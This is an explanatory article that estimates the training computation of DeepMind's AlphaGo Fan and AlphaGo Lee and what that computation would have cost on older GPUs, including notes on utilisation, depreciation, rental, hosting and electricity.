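# What AlphaGo's training would have cost on hardware available before 2015

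## What AlphaGo was and what its cost can mean

In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a Go professional. DeepMind, the Google laboratory in London that built it, trained its neural networks on only 50 graphics processors at a time, although a common explanation for why no program had won earlier is that the hardware did not exist.

AlphaGo plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Players capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who secures more territory wins. In October 2015 the version now called AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match. In March 2016 a later and larger version, AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

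Computers had beaten people at other classic games long before AlphaGo. DeepMind's announcement of the Fan Hui result (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) lists noughts and crosses in 1952, checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997.

### Why Go resisted search

A chess program looks ahead by listing its legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, building a tree of possible games. If each position offers b moves and a game lasts d turns, the whole tree holds about bᵈ sequences. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the AlphaGo paper by Silver, Huang and colleagues, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10¹²³ sequences for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

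Other researchers assume longer games. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, estimate about 200 moves a turn and 300 turns, and Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) give more than 250 moves and about 350 turns. The length of a game affects the cost of training because a network that plays against itself has to run once for every move, so a game of 300 moves takes twice as much computation as one of 150. It makes no practical difference to exhaustive search, which is already impossible with 250¹⁵⁰ sequences of moves. AlphaGo played its training games out to the end, so the longer figures are probably the better guide to its cost.

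The number of possible games is only part of the difficulty, because nobody can search chess's 10¹²³ sequences either. Chess programs stop after a number of moves and score the position, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. Go positions can't be scored this way, because all stones are alike, one player's lead in territory often comes with a better strategic position for the opponent, and a stone from the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best hand-written scoring rules judged positions at beginner level. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis that compared people and programs across fifteen games, Allis (1994) blamed the programs' weaknesses on their inability to learn from experience, and found that obstacle especially conspicuous in bridge and Go.

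Progress in computer Go came in 2006 from replacing scoring rules with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. Each simulated game is called a rollout. If rollouts after move A end in a win 73% of the time and rollouts after move B 54%, A looks better. The program then runs more rollouts on the promising branches, so the tree grows deeper there than elsewhere.

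Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu (beginner) up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan, and the gap in rank between two players equals the number of extra stones the weaker one needs for an even game. Before Monte Carlo tree search, the strongest programs were ranked about 6 kyu. By 2015 they had reached roughly 6 dan, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017). Against professionals, MoGo needed nine extra stones in 2008 and seven against a top professional in 2009, and Crazy Stone needed four by mid-2014. A straight line through those three results would reach an even game around 2020, though three results are weak evidence and Schaeffer and colleagues thought that progress had slowed. At the end of 2014 the best programs were only very strong amateurs, according to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014).

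Researchers had already tried adding hardware to this method. MoGo ran on 800 cores of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens, but the gain was smaller than one might hope. Rollouts that run at the same time cannot use one another's results, so a parallel search plays worse than a serial one with the same number of rollouts. Experts expected programs to need at least ten more years to beat top players. That figure appears in *Learning to Play* (2026), in Silver and colleagues, and in Hassabis's *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), which attributes it to "many experts". All three were written after the win, two of them by people on the winning side.

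### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. A computer tunes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, on examples. DeepMind trained three networks one after another, using each to help train the next.

The policy network takes a position and gives a probability to each legal move. It has 13 layers, most of which in AlphaGo Fan have 192 filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the board. DeepMind trained the network on 28.4 million positions from strong amateurs' games on the KGS Go Server, adjusting its weights to make the human's move in each position more likely. On positions not used in training, the 192-filter network predicted the human's move 55.4% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group. A larger, slower version reached 57.0%.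 Without search, the larger version won 69% of its games against the 192-filter network. Inside AlphaGo's search it won 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 4.8.

DeepMind next improved a copy of this network by self-play. The copy played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

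The value network has nearly the same shape but gives a single number, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. DeepMind first trained it on whole human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network memorised results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the self-play network generate more than 30 million games and took a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data, close enough to show that the network had stopped memorising.

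AlphaGo uses a much simpler policy for rollouts, built on small stone patterns. DeepMind trained it and the original policy network on human games in the first stage, before any self-play. The rollout policy matches the human move only 24.2% of the time, but chooses a move in 2 microseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

The tree search combines these parts. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus that grows with the policy network's probability for the move and shrinks with each visit. At the end of the branch, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of the position, the value network's output (v) and the result of a rollout (z, which is +1 or −1). If v is 0.2 and the rollout ends in a win, the position scores 0.6. That score updates the averages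 of all the moves on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The search uses the policy network trained only on human games, because it worked better there than the stronger version later trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect the reason is that people spread their attention over a wider range of good moves. The self-play network therefore contributed to the match indirectly, through the games that trained the value network.

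DeepMind measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed using Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of D points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 230 points gives 79%. The version that played Fan Hui was rated 3,140 and Fan Hui 2,908, which predicts about eight wins in ten. They played five formal and five informal games, and AlphaGo won eight of the ten, but this doesn't independently confirm the ratings because DeepMind used those games to calculate them.

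On a single machine at five seconds a move, the complete program had an Elo rating of 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,177 without rollouts and to 2,416 without the value network. Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, was rated 1,929. A team with only the policy network and rollouts would therefore have beaten the best existing program's rating by nearly 500 points, but been almost 500 below Fan Hui and won perhaps one game in eighteen against him. At least on that machine, the program needed the value network, and the 30 million games used to train it, to beat a professional.

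### The units of computing

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip designed to draw images. It performs the same operation on many numbers at once, while an ordinary processor, or CPU, works on a few things at a time. This suits a Go network, because a filter repeats the same calculation at each of the 361 points on the board, and the GPU can do those calculations at the same time. A GPU-day is one GPU running for 24 hours.

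A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A filter in the middle of AlphaGo's policy network covers a 3-by-3 patch in each of the 192 outputs of the layer below. Applying the filter at one point on the board takes 1,728 multiplications and as many additions, or 3,456 FLOPs.

Peak throughput is the number of FLOPs per second (FLOP/s) that a chip can reach in theory, and achieved throughput is the rate a program actually reaches. Suppose a card has a peak of 1 trillion FLOP/s and a program achieves 300 billion. Its utilisation is then 30%, and a job that would take an hour at peak takes three hours and twenty minutes. Throughput falls short of the peak because the chip waits for data part of the time, or because the software leaves some of its arithmetic units idle.

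A minibatch is the group of examples that the computer processes before adjusting the weights. In the training on human games, each minibatch held 16 positions, and the computer adjusted the weights using the average of the 16 corrections. Larger minibatches usually keep a GPU busier. During a match, AlphaGo sent positions to its GPUs one at a time to get each answer back as soon as possible.

### Three costs

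The final run is the computation that produced the networks AlphaGo used in the match. For AlphaGo Fan, training used 50 GPUs for about four weeks in all. The final run also includes playing the 30 million games for the value network, but Silver and colleagues do not report how much hardware that took.

Project compute is the final run plus all the experiments, failed attempts and test games that led to it. DeepMind published no total, but it is known to have done a good deal of work beyond the final run. The team trained policy networks of four sizes and others that received only part of the input, ran tournaments between variants of the program, and tested the search on up to 280 GPUs. It also ran the self-play training twice, using the value network from the first pass to steady the second. The second pass added only a little strength and a team could skip it, so it belongs with project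 compute rather than the final run.

AlphaGo could play on one computer with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, but against Fan Hui it ran on a cluster with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, more than three times as many GPUs as training used at any one moment. The cluster was busy only for hours, and a three-hour game on 176 GPUs uses 22 GPU-days, less than half of a single day of training. The match is therefore cheap for a team that rents its hardware, but it may be the largest expense for a team that has to buy it.

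People who cite AlphaGo's hardware use rarely distinguish between these three. For example, RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, apparently a repost of DeepMind's announcement, uses the phrase "a huge amount of computing power", which could describe any of them.

### With the method and without it

Whether someone could have paid for AlphaGo earlier also depends on what they knew. Suppose a team in 2010 had the full recipe: the layout of the networks, the 48 planes of input, the order of the stages, the size of each weight adjustment, and the advice to take one position per game. It would still have to write its own software and find enough human games, and KGS would have had fewer on record by then. The cost of the final run could be estimated by dividing its FLOPs by the achieved throughput of a card of the time, then pricing the resulting GPU-days.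 Achieved throughput is the least certain figure, but its limits can be estimated. The cost of the match machine can be estimated in the same way.

A team that has to find the method must also pay for project compute, and nobody knows how many failed attempts it would need. In July 2014, fifteen months before the Fan Hui match, Schaeffer and colleagues advised Go programmers to "skip the evaluation process entirely", whereas AlphaGo's value network evaluates positions. But the ingredients were already published. Silver and colleagues cite a 2008 paper on imitating Go experts with convolutional networks, the type that AlphaGo uses, and work from 1994 onwards that trained such networks to judge positions on small boards, where they played at weak kyu level. Faster chips might have made those attempts look promising sooner, or researchers might have ignored them anyway because they had settled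 on rollouts.

Slow hardware lengthens every experiment this team runs, as well as the final training run. Training the policy network on human games took DeepMind about three weeks. On the same number of cards at a tenth of the speed, it would take thirty weeks, and ten attempts, one after another, would take almost six years. Adding cards would shorten that only as far as the training can run in parallel.

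## The computation behind AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee

Estimating the cost of training AlphaGo on an older GPU requires the number of operations in its final training run. Silver and colleagues don't give that number, but they describe AlphaGo Fan in enough detail to estimate it in two ways. One is to count the arithmetic that the networks required, and the other is to multiply the GPU time DeepMind used by the speed of a typical GPU. The second estimate is three to four times larger than the first. For AlphaGo Lee, both methods depend on guesses because DeepMind published much less about it.

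### AlphaGo Fan's training stages

Silver and colleagues describe three training stages, each using 50 GPUs. In the table, a step is one update to the network's weights, based on one minibatch.

| Stage | Work done | Time on 50 GPUs | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, from human games | 340 million steps of 16 positions | about 3 weeks | 1,050 |
| Policy network, from self-play | 10,000 steps of 128 games | 1 day | 50 |
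| Value network | 50 million steps of 32 positions | 1 week | 350 |
| Total | | about 4 weeks | 1,450 |

Learning from human games took almost three quarters of the GPU time. DeepMind had 28.4 million positions to train on, and the eight rotations and reflections of each made 227 million examples. The network processed each example about 24 times, for a total of 5.44 billion positions. The rollout policy adds almost nothing to the cost, since it has no layers and learned from only 8 million positions, played on another server, Tygem.

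The table leaves out the 30 million self-play games behind the value network, for which DeepMind reported no GPU time.

### Counting the operations

A forward pass is the calculation that turns one position into the network's answer. Its cost follows from the sizes of the layers. A filter in the middle of the policy network needs 3,456 FLOPs at each point on the board. Each middle layer has 192 filters, and DeepMind pads the edges with zeros so that every layer covers all 361 points. The whole network therefore costs:

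- First layer, where each filter covers a 5-by-5 patch of 48 input planes: 2,400 × 192 × 361 ≈ 166 million FLOPs.
- Eleven middle layers: 11 × 3,456 × 192 × 361 ≈ 2,635 million FLOPs.
- Last layer, a single 1-by-1 filter: 384 × 361 ≈ 0.1 million FLOPs.

The sum is 2.80 billion FLOPs. The value network has one more input plane and a small extra block at the end, which bring its total to 2.81 billion.

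Training takes more computation than answering, because the computer also has to work out how to change the weights. It does this in a backward pass, which runs through the layers in reverse. At each layer it calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and how much each input did, so that it can pass the correction down to the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that records how much computation AI systems use, therefore recommends multiplying the forward pass by three, which gives 8.4 billion FLOPs per training position. This is about 2% too high here, because the first layer has no layer below it that needs the correction.

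For the two stages that train on single positions, the rest is multiplication:

- Policy network, from human games: 340 million × 16 × 8.4 billion ≈ 4.6×10¹⁹ FLOPs.
- Value network: 50 million × 32 × 8.4 billion ≈ 1.3×10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The figures here count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, uses the same convention, as chip makers usually do when they quote peak speeds. Some authors count the pair as one operation, which halves every figure, so comparing these totals with others requires checking how the other author counts.

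### How long the self-play games were

Silver and colleagues don't report the average length of a self-play game, but one of their comparisons allows an estimate. They tested the value network against the average of 100 rollouts per position by the self-play policy network, and say that a single run of the value network came close to the same accuracy with 15,000 times less computation. A value network run takes about as much computation as one policy network move, so the 100 rollouts must have taken about 15,000 moves, or 150 moves each. If the test positions were on average halfway through a game, a full game had about 300 moves. That is closer to the upper estimates of game length than to the usual 150, as one would expect when neither player resigns.

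For training, DeepMind played a single game for each position, so it needed 30 million games. The 100 rollouts were used only in the accuracy test. Applying that number to training by mistake would give 3 billion games and almost 50,000 GPU-days for this job, far more than everything else in the final run.

In the self-play stage, the network used one forward pass to choose each move. DeepMind then replayed the games to adjust the weights, which takes a forward and a backward pass for every move the network learns from. Together these count as three forward passes. If the network learned only from its own moves, which are half of the total, the average is 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 forward passes per move. For 1.28 million games of 300 moves, this comes to 2.7×10¹⁸ FLOPs.

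Generating a game for the value network involves no learning, so it costs one forward pass per move:

30 million games × 300 moves × 2.8 billion FLOPs ≈ 2.5×10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The GPU time needed to play the 30 million games can be estimated from the self-play stage, where 1.28 million games took 50 GPU-days. At the same rate, 23.4 times as many games would take 1,170 GPU-days. These games need no learning, so dividing by 2.5 gives about 470 GPU-days.

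The factor of 2.5 forward passes per move is an interpretation. Silver and colleagues' formula adds up corrections over every move in a game, and if the network learned from both sides' moves, the average would be 4 passes and the estimate would fall to about 290 GPU-days. The reported training time of 50 GPU-days fits 2.5 better. A forward pass took 4.8 milliseconds in DeepMind's tests, so 1.28 million games of 300 moves should take 53 GPU-days at 2.5 passes per move and 85 at 4.

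DeepMind may have had to play more than 30 million games to get its 30 million training examples. For each game, it picked a move number at random between 1 and 450. The network trained on human games played up to that move, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. The position just after the random move became the training example, so a game that ended before the chosen move would yield none. If games averaged 300 moves, about a third would have ended too early, and DeepMind would have had to play 45 million games, adding 1.3×10¹⁹ FLOPs.

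| Stage | FLOPs | GPU-days | FLOP/s achieved per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, from human games | 4.6×10¹⁹ | 1,050 | 0.50 trillion |
| Policy network, from self-play | 0.3×10¹⁹ | 50 | 0.6 trillion |
| Value network | 1.3×10¹⁹ | 350 | 0.45 trillion |
| Three reported stages | 6.2×10¹⁹ | 1,450 | 0.49 trillion |
| Generating 30 million games | 2.5×10¹⁹ | about 470 (estimate) | 0.6 trillion |
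| Whole final run | 8.7×10¹⁹ | about 1,920 | 0.5 trillion |

Assuming games of 200 moves would lower the total to 7.8×10¹⁹ FLOPs, and including the wasted games would raise it to 10²⁰. The final run of AlphaGo Fan therefore took between 8×10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the uncertainty comes almost entirely from self-play. The estimate for the computation on human games, which is more than half of the total, uses numbers that DeepMind published.

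The count covers only the networks' arithmetic. It excludes the work of preparing each position's 48 input planes, which record features such as how many empty points lie next to a group and whether a capturing sequence called a ladder would work. DeepMind prepared the planes in advance for the human games, but self-play keeps producing new positions, about 9 billion of them for the value network's games alone. CPUs may have done some of this work, and Silver and colleagues give no figure for it.

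### About a tenth of a typical card's peak

DeepMind's GPUs each achieved about half a trillion FLOP/s over the three reported stages. This is consistent with the time for a single evaluation. If a forward pass of 2.8 billion FLOP takes 4.8 milliseconds, the GPU performs 2.8 billion / 0.0048 ≈ 0.58 trillion FLOP/s. Training on one position should take three times as long, or 14.4 milliseconds. It took 16.7 milliseconds of GPU time per position on human games and 18.9 for the value network. The evaluation and training times come from different parts of the project, and they agree well enough to suggest that the operation count is about right.

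Elsewhere, Silver and colleagues round the time for a move to 3 milliseconds, which implies 0.93 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, learning from human games should have taken 570 GPU-days, but it took 1,050. Either the training hardware ran closer to the slower time, or something other than arithmetic took up nearly half of the run.

A typical GPU of the time could in theory do far more. Epoch AI averaged the peak speeds of the GPUs that researchers reported using and got 4.96 trillion FLOP/s for 2015 at 32-bit precision, the usual format then. DeepMind's utilisation was about 10% relative to that average.

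Communication between machines seems an obvious explanation. DeepMind trained with DistBelief, Google's software for distributed training, and let each GPU send its gradients without waiting for the others. The policy network has about 3.9 million weights, which take up 15 megabytes. The 50 GPUs together completed 187 steps a second, so they would have sent nearly 3 gigabytes of gradients every second and needed fresh weights in return. Some work was also wasted, because the other 49 GPUs typically changed the weights about 50 times while one GPU finished a step, and DeepMind discarded any gradient more than 100 steps out of date.

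But most of the gap came from the way the software used the GPU rather than from communication. A single forward pass takes 4.8 milliseconds and involves no exchange of weights, yet its speed is only 12% of the average peak. Training ran below that forward-pass speed by about 14% on human games and about 24% for the value network.

In DeepMind's timings of other networks, wider layers kept the GPU busier. A network with 128 filters ran at 0.46 trillion FLOP/s, one with 192 at 0.58 trillion, and one with 256 at 0.69 trillion. A fixed overhead per layer could explain this, because a middle layer with 192 filters would need only about 50 microseconds of arithmetic at 4.96 trillion FLOP/s. Batching normally spreads such overhead over several positions, but it hardly helped here. The 256-filter network took 55.3 milliseconds to run on eight versions of a position together, 7.8 times as long as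 on one. The bottleneck must have been something that grew with the number of positions, such as moving data in and out of the GPU's memory, or a convolution routine that handled positions one by one. Epoch AI names slow memory as a common reason why GPUs fall short of their peak, and notes that full speed requires particular batch and layer sizes. A network of narrow layers on a small board may not have met those conditions.

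The cards may also have been slower than average. Silver and colleagues never name the GPU model. The average peak in Epoch AI's list is 3.35 trillion FLOP/s for 2014 and 1.58 trillion for 2012 and 2013. If DeepMind had used cards like those from 2012, its utilisation would have been 31%, which is unremarkable. Google may well have had older cards in its data centres, so the published record doesn't show how much of the gap was wasted capacity and how much was older hardware.

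This uncertainty matters less for estimates on earlier hardware, because the count of 8.7×10¹⁹ operations doesn't depend on how fast DeepMind's GPUs were. A card from 2010 would have to perform the same arithmetic, and its speed would depend on its own peak performance and the software of 2010.

### Estimates from GPU time

The usual way to estimate computation when a network's structure is unknown is to multiply GPU time by peak speed and by an assumed utilisation. Epoch AI recommends 0.4 for networks other than large language models and mentions about 0.3 for training on many GPUs at once. For the three reported stages this gives:

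1,450 GPU-days × 86,400 seconds × 4.96 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.5×10²⁰ FLOPs,

or 1.9×10²⁰ at a utilisation of 0.3. Adding the 470 GPU-days for the value network's games raises the range to between 2.5×10²⁰ and 3.3×10²⁰. These totals are three to four times the operation count, because they assume three to four times the utilisation that DeepMind's own figures imply.

Assuming a utilisation of 0.3 or 0.4 is reasonable on average. In Epoch AI's own tests on single GPUs, convolutional networks reached between 30% and 75% of peak. But Epoch AI also cites a subjective estimate of 10% for teams that don't try hard to optimise, and AlphaGo Fan's utilisation was similarly low, though perhaps not for lack of effort. Where both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations for its database, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. Counting operations is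 also better here, because using the GPU-time total to price AlphaGo on a 2010 card would include the cost of arithmetic that DeepMind's cards never performed.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected compute estimates for 123 notable systems and argued that a new era of unusually large models began with AlphaGo in late 2015. Its trend line for these models starts at 4×10²¹ FLOPs in September 2015, which is 46 times the operation count for AlphaGo Fan. That starting value comes from fitting a line to 16 systems, most of them from later years, and is easy to mistake for an estimate of AlphaGo's own compute.

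Their data are more useful for comparing AlphaGo with other research at the time. The trend line for ordinary systems was at about 3×10¹⁸ FLOPs at the start of 2016, so AlphaGo Fan used roughly 30 times as much computation as a typical notable system. Computation for ordinary systems was doubling about every six months, which puts AlphaGo Fan about two and a half years ahead of the trend. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that large companies with bigger training budgets made the jump possible. They also say they are not confident in their distinction between large and ordinary models, which they first drew by intuition and then justified with a statistical threshold. Their comparison shows how much computation other researchers chose to use, and earlier teams could have chosen to use more.

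### The cost of the experiments, and a cheaper AlphaGo

The published experiments give a partial idea of how much the whole project cost beyond the final run.

Besides the match version of the policy network, DeepMind trained versions with 128, 256 and 384 filters, and three with 192 filters that used only 4, 12 or 20 of the 48 input planes. The 384-filter version needs 10.9 billion FLOPs for a forward pass, almost four times as many as the match version, because the computation in a layer grows with the square of its width. If DeepMind trained all six for the full 340 million steps, they took about 4.1×10²⁰ FLOPs, almost five times as many as the entire final run. Some may have trained for less time, so this is closer to an upper bound for these six networks than a best estimate. It also leaves out any experiments that DeepMind did not publish.

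The second pass through the training pipeline, which used the value network to stabilize self-play training, was a smaller addition. DeepMind had to repeat the self-play stage. If it also generated new games and trained a new value network from them, the second pass took about 870 GPU-days in total. Including the published experiments and the second pass, the whole project would have taken five or six times as much computation as the final run. Unpublished failures would add an amount that nobody outside DeepMind can quantify.

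The same experiments also suggest that a team could have saved money by training a smaller network. The network with 128 filters predicted 54.6% of human moves correctly, against 55.4% for the match version, and won only 36% of games against it when both played without search. Inside AlphaGo's search it won 53%, because each evaluation took 2.8 milliseconds instead of 4.8, so the search could look at more positions. A forward pass takes 1.28 billion FLOPs, less than half as many as in the match version. Using the smaller network for the stage that learns from human games would have cut that stage from 4.6×10¹⁹ to 2.1×10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the whole final run by more than a quarter, with no measurable loss in match play.

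The saving might not apply to the later stages. The value network trains on games that the policy network plays without search, and the smaller policy network was clearly weaker without search. DeepMind reported no test of a smaller value network. Still, a team with the full recipe and little money would have had good reason to try 128 filters first. DeepMind's final run used 8.7×10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is probably more than the minimum needed to beat Fan Hui.

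### AlphaGo Lee

DeepMind never published a full account of how it trained AlphaGo Lee. Most of the public information is in a short description in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on its successor, AlphaGo Zero. The paper describes AlphaGo Lee as similar to AlphaGo Fan in most respects and lists the main differences. The policy and value networks were larger, with 12 convolutional layers of 256 filters, and DeepMind trained them for more steps. The value network learned from fast games that the complete AlphaGo program, including search, played against itself, instead of games between policy networks without search. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, using each improved program to produce the games for the next. Training took several months.

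AlphaGo Lee still began with human games. Andy Okun, reporting on a talk by AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver at the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen, wrote that both early versions learned from hundreds of thousands of games between skilled human players. The self-play data supplemented these games.

The computation for AlphaGo Lee's larger networks is the easiest part to estimate. With the same 48 input planes, a forward pass takes 4.9 billion FLOPs, 1.75 times as many as in AlphaGo Fan. Repeating AlphaGo Fan's training on human games and its value training at this size would take about 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 2×10²⁰ with twice as many steps. Each extra round of value training would add at least 2×10¹⁹ if it were as long as AlphaGo Fan's.

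The computation for the games played with search is much harder to estimate, and was probably far greater. Search runs the networks many times per move, while a policy network playing alone runs once. DeepMind hasn't said how many evaluations AlphaGo used per move in these fast games, or how many games it played. The table shows the computation for one round of self-play under different guesses. It assumes games of 200 moves, which are shorter than AlphaGo Fan's because a program that searches can resign.

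| Network evaluations per move | 5 million games | 30 million games |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5×10¹⁹ FLOPs | 3×10²⁰ FLOPs |
| 100 | 5×10²⁰ FLOPs | 3×10²¹ FLOPs |
| 1,000 | 5×10²¹ FLOPs | 3×10²² FLOPs |

The entries differ by a factor of 600, and several rounds would multiply any of them. AlphaGo Zero later used 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, so hundreds of simulations per move or more would not have been unusual for DeepMind. The number of games could well have been below 30 million. For AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind took one position from each game to stop the value network memorising results. When each game takes a hundred times as much computation, there is a strong reason to accept some risk of memorisation and take several positions from each.

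Hardware can help narrow the range. In its published tests of AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind used up to 280 GPUs at once. If it had kept that many busy for the five months between the two matches, each running at the 0.69 trillion FLOP/s that it measured for a 256-filter network, they would have performed about 2.5×10²¹ FLOPs. The 50 GPUs that it used to train AlphaGo Fan would have performed 4.5×10²⁰ in the same time. DeepMind could have used more than 280 chips, since Google owned many more than one experiment needed.

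DeepMind's next programs give an upper limit on the computation used to train AlphaGo Lee. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017, were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs, and they used over ten times as much as any earlier model. If Master used only slightly more than 10²³ FLOPs, AlphaGo Lee, an earlier model, must have used less than about 10²². That would rule out the combination of 30 million games and 1,000 evaluations per move, even for a single round.

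These limits put AlphaGo Lee between about 5×10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs. The geometric mean of that range is about 2×10²¹, more than 20 times the final run of AlphaGo Fan. This central figure is a guess and could plausibly be off by a factor of five in either direction. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by their likely error. Its best grade means a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, and its lowest means a 90% chance of being within a factor of 31. The operation count for AlphaGo Fan would deserve the best grade, and any single number for AlphaGo Lee would deserve the lowest.

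DeepMind published the size of the networks and the repeated rounds of self-play. The length of each round, the number of games, the evaluations per move, and the number and type of chips are all guesses. AlphaGo Lee played its match on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips built for neural networks. DeepMind started using them for AlphaGo in 2016, according to *Learning to Play*. It may have generated some of the self-play games on them too. TPUs can do integer arithmetic on numbers as short as 8 bits, and these operations are not strictly FLOPs. Epoch AI counts each integer operation as one FLOP when a model relied on such operations, and a team without TPUs would have had to do the same work in floating point on its GPUs.

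The extra training computation helped produce a much stronger program. In DeepMind's tournament for the AlphaGo Zero paper, AlphaGo Lee had an Elo rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144, a gap that implies AlphaGo Lee would win about 97% of their games. Some of the gap came from match hardware, since AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs could evaluate positions faster than AlphaGo Fan's 176 GPUs. The published ratings don't separate the effect of match hardware from that of training.

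## How to price that computation on older hardware

Turning the 8.7×10¹⁹ operations of AlphaGo Fan's final run into a price requires a card's speed and the cost of using it for a day:

GPU-days = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 86,400)

Cost = GPU-days × price per GPU-day

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula, in hours, to estimate what AI companies spent on training.

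A hypothetical card that costs $500 and sustains 30% of its peak 1 trillion FLOP/s would perform 2.6×10¹⁶ FLOPs a day. At that rate, the final run would take about 3,360 GPU-days, which is nine years on one card or eight weeks on 60.

The formula treats these two cases as equal, but a team in 2010 might not have been able to choose between them. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the computation behind well-known AI results, reports that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few groups could train on more. The final run would take 420 days on eight of the imaginary cards, so the formula's price assumes a team that can keep dozens of cards busy at once, as DeepMind did with 50.

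### Buying, writing off and renting

The simplest way to price a GPU-day is to assume that the team buys the cards for this job and throws them away afterwards. Sixty of the hypothetical cards cost $30,000, or about $9 per GPU-day over eight weeks. Finishing in four weeks would take 120 cards and $60,000, which doubles the price to about $18 per GPU-day.

A team that has other uses for its cards can charge the job for only the part of the cards' life that it uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumes that a developer replaces its hardware every two years. The imaginary card then costs $0.68 a day, and the final run costs $2,300. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that a card loses value as better cards come out, and estimates that it is worth 72% of its purchase price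 after a year. The paper's formula charges about 32% of the starting value for each year of use, which gives $1,500 for the final run.

Hardware can cost far more to buy than it loses in value during a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, cost $800 million to buy, but that the final run cost only $40 million in depreciation and electricity. Depreciation is the better measure of what the work cost, but whether a team could have started at all depends more on the purchase price.

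Hourly rental prices simplify the calculation because they already cover the computer around the card, electricity and maintenance. They also include the provider's profit, so Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on what a developer with its own hardware pays. In Cottier and colleagues' data, costs based on rental prices were on average about twice the written-off costs.

Both methods could be checked against reported spending in only two cases. For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, the estimates were $0.8 million using written-off hardware prices and $2.0 million using rental prices. The project reported spending about $3 million including experiments, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. For OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, the reported cost was $1.98 million, higher than both the rental estimate of $1.5 million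 and the written-off estimate of $0.7 million. Rental prices are therefore a less reliable upper limit in practice than in theory, and written-off prices are probably too low for a team with a single project.

### Host computers, electricity and staff

The price of the cards leaves out the servers that hold them and the network that connects the servers. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers with those of the GPUs inside and found that a complete server costs about 1.64 times as much as its GPUs. They add 23% to the server price for the network. This roughly doubles the hardware bill, so the 60 imaginary cards would cost about $60,000 with servers and networking, instead of $30,000 alone.

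These factors come from data-centre hardware sold from 2016 onwards, with cards that cost between $5,700 and $15,000. For a $500 card, a 64% surcharge is $320, so a host for four cards would have to cost less than $1,300. That might buy an ordinary desktop computer, but not much more.

Electricity is easier to estimate. Cottier and colleagues multiply the hardware's rated power by the hours of use, the average share of that power it draws (75% for GPUs), and an allowance for cooling and power distribution (1.25 for most data centres). If the imaginary card and its share of the host are rated at 400 watts, the final run takes about 30,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $1,800 at $0.06 each.

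Electricity made up 9% of hardware and energy costs on average in Cottier and colleagues' sample of modern training runs, but it makes up more than a quarter for the imaginary card, even after doubling the written-off price to cover hosts and networking. A slow, cheap card has to run for many more hours to do the same arithmetic, and the price of electricity doesn't fall to compensate. Leaving out electricity would therefore seriously understate the cost of training on the oldest cards.

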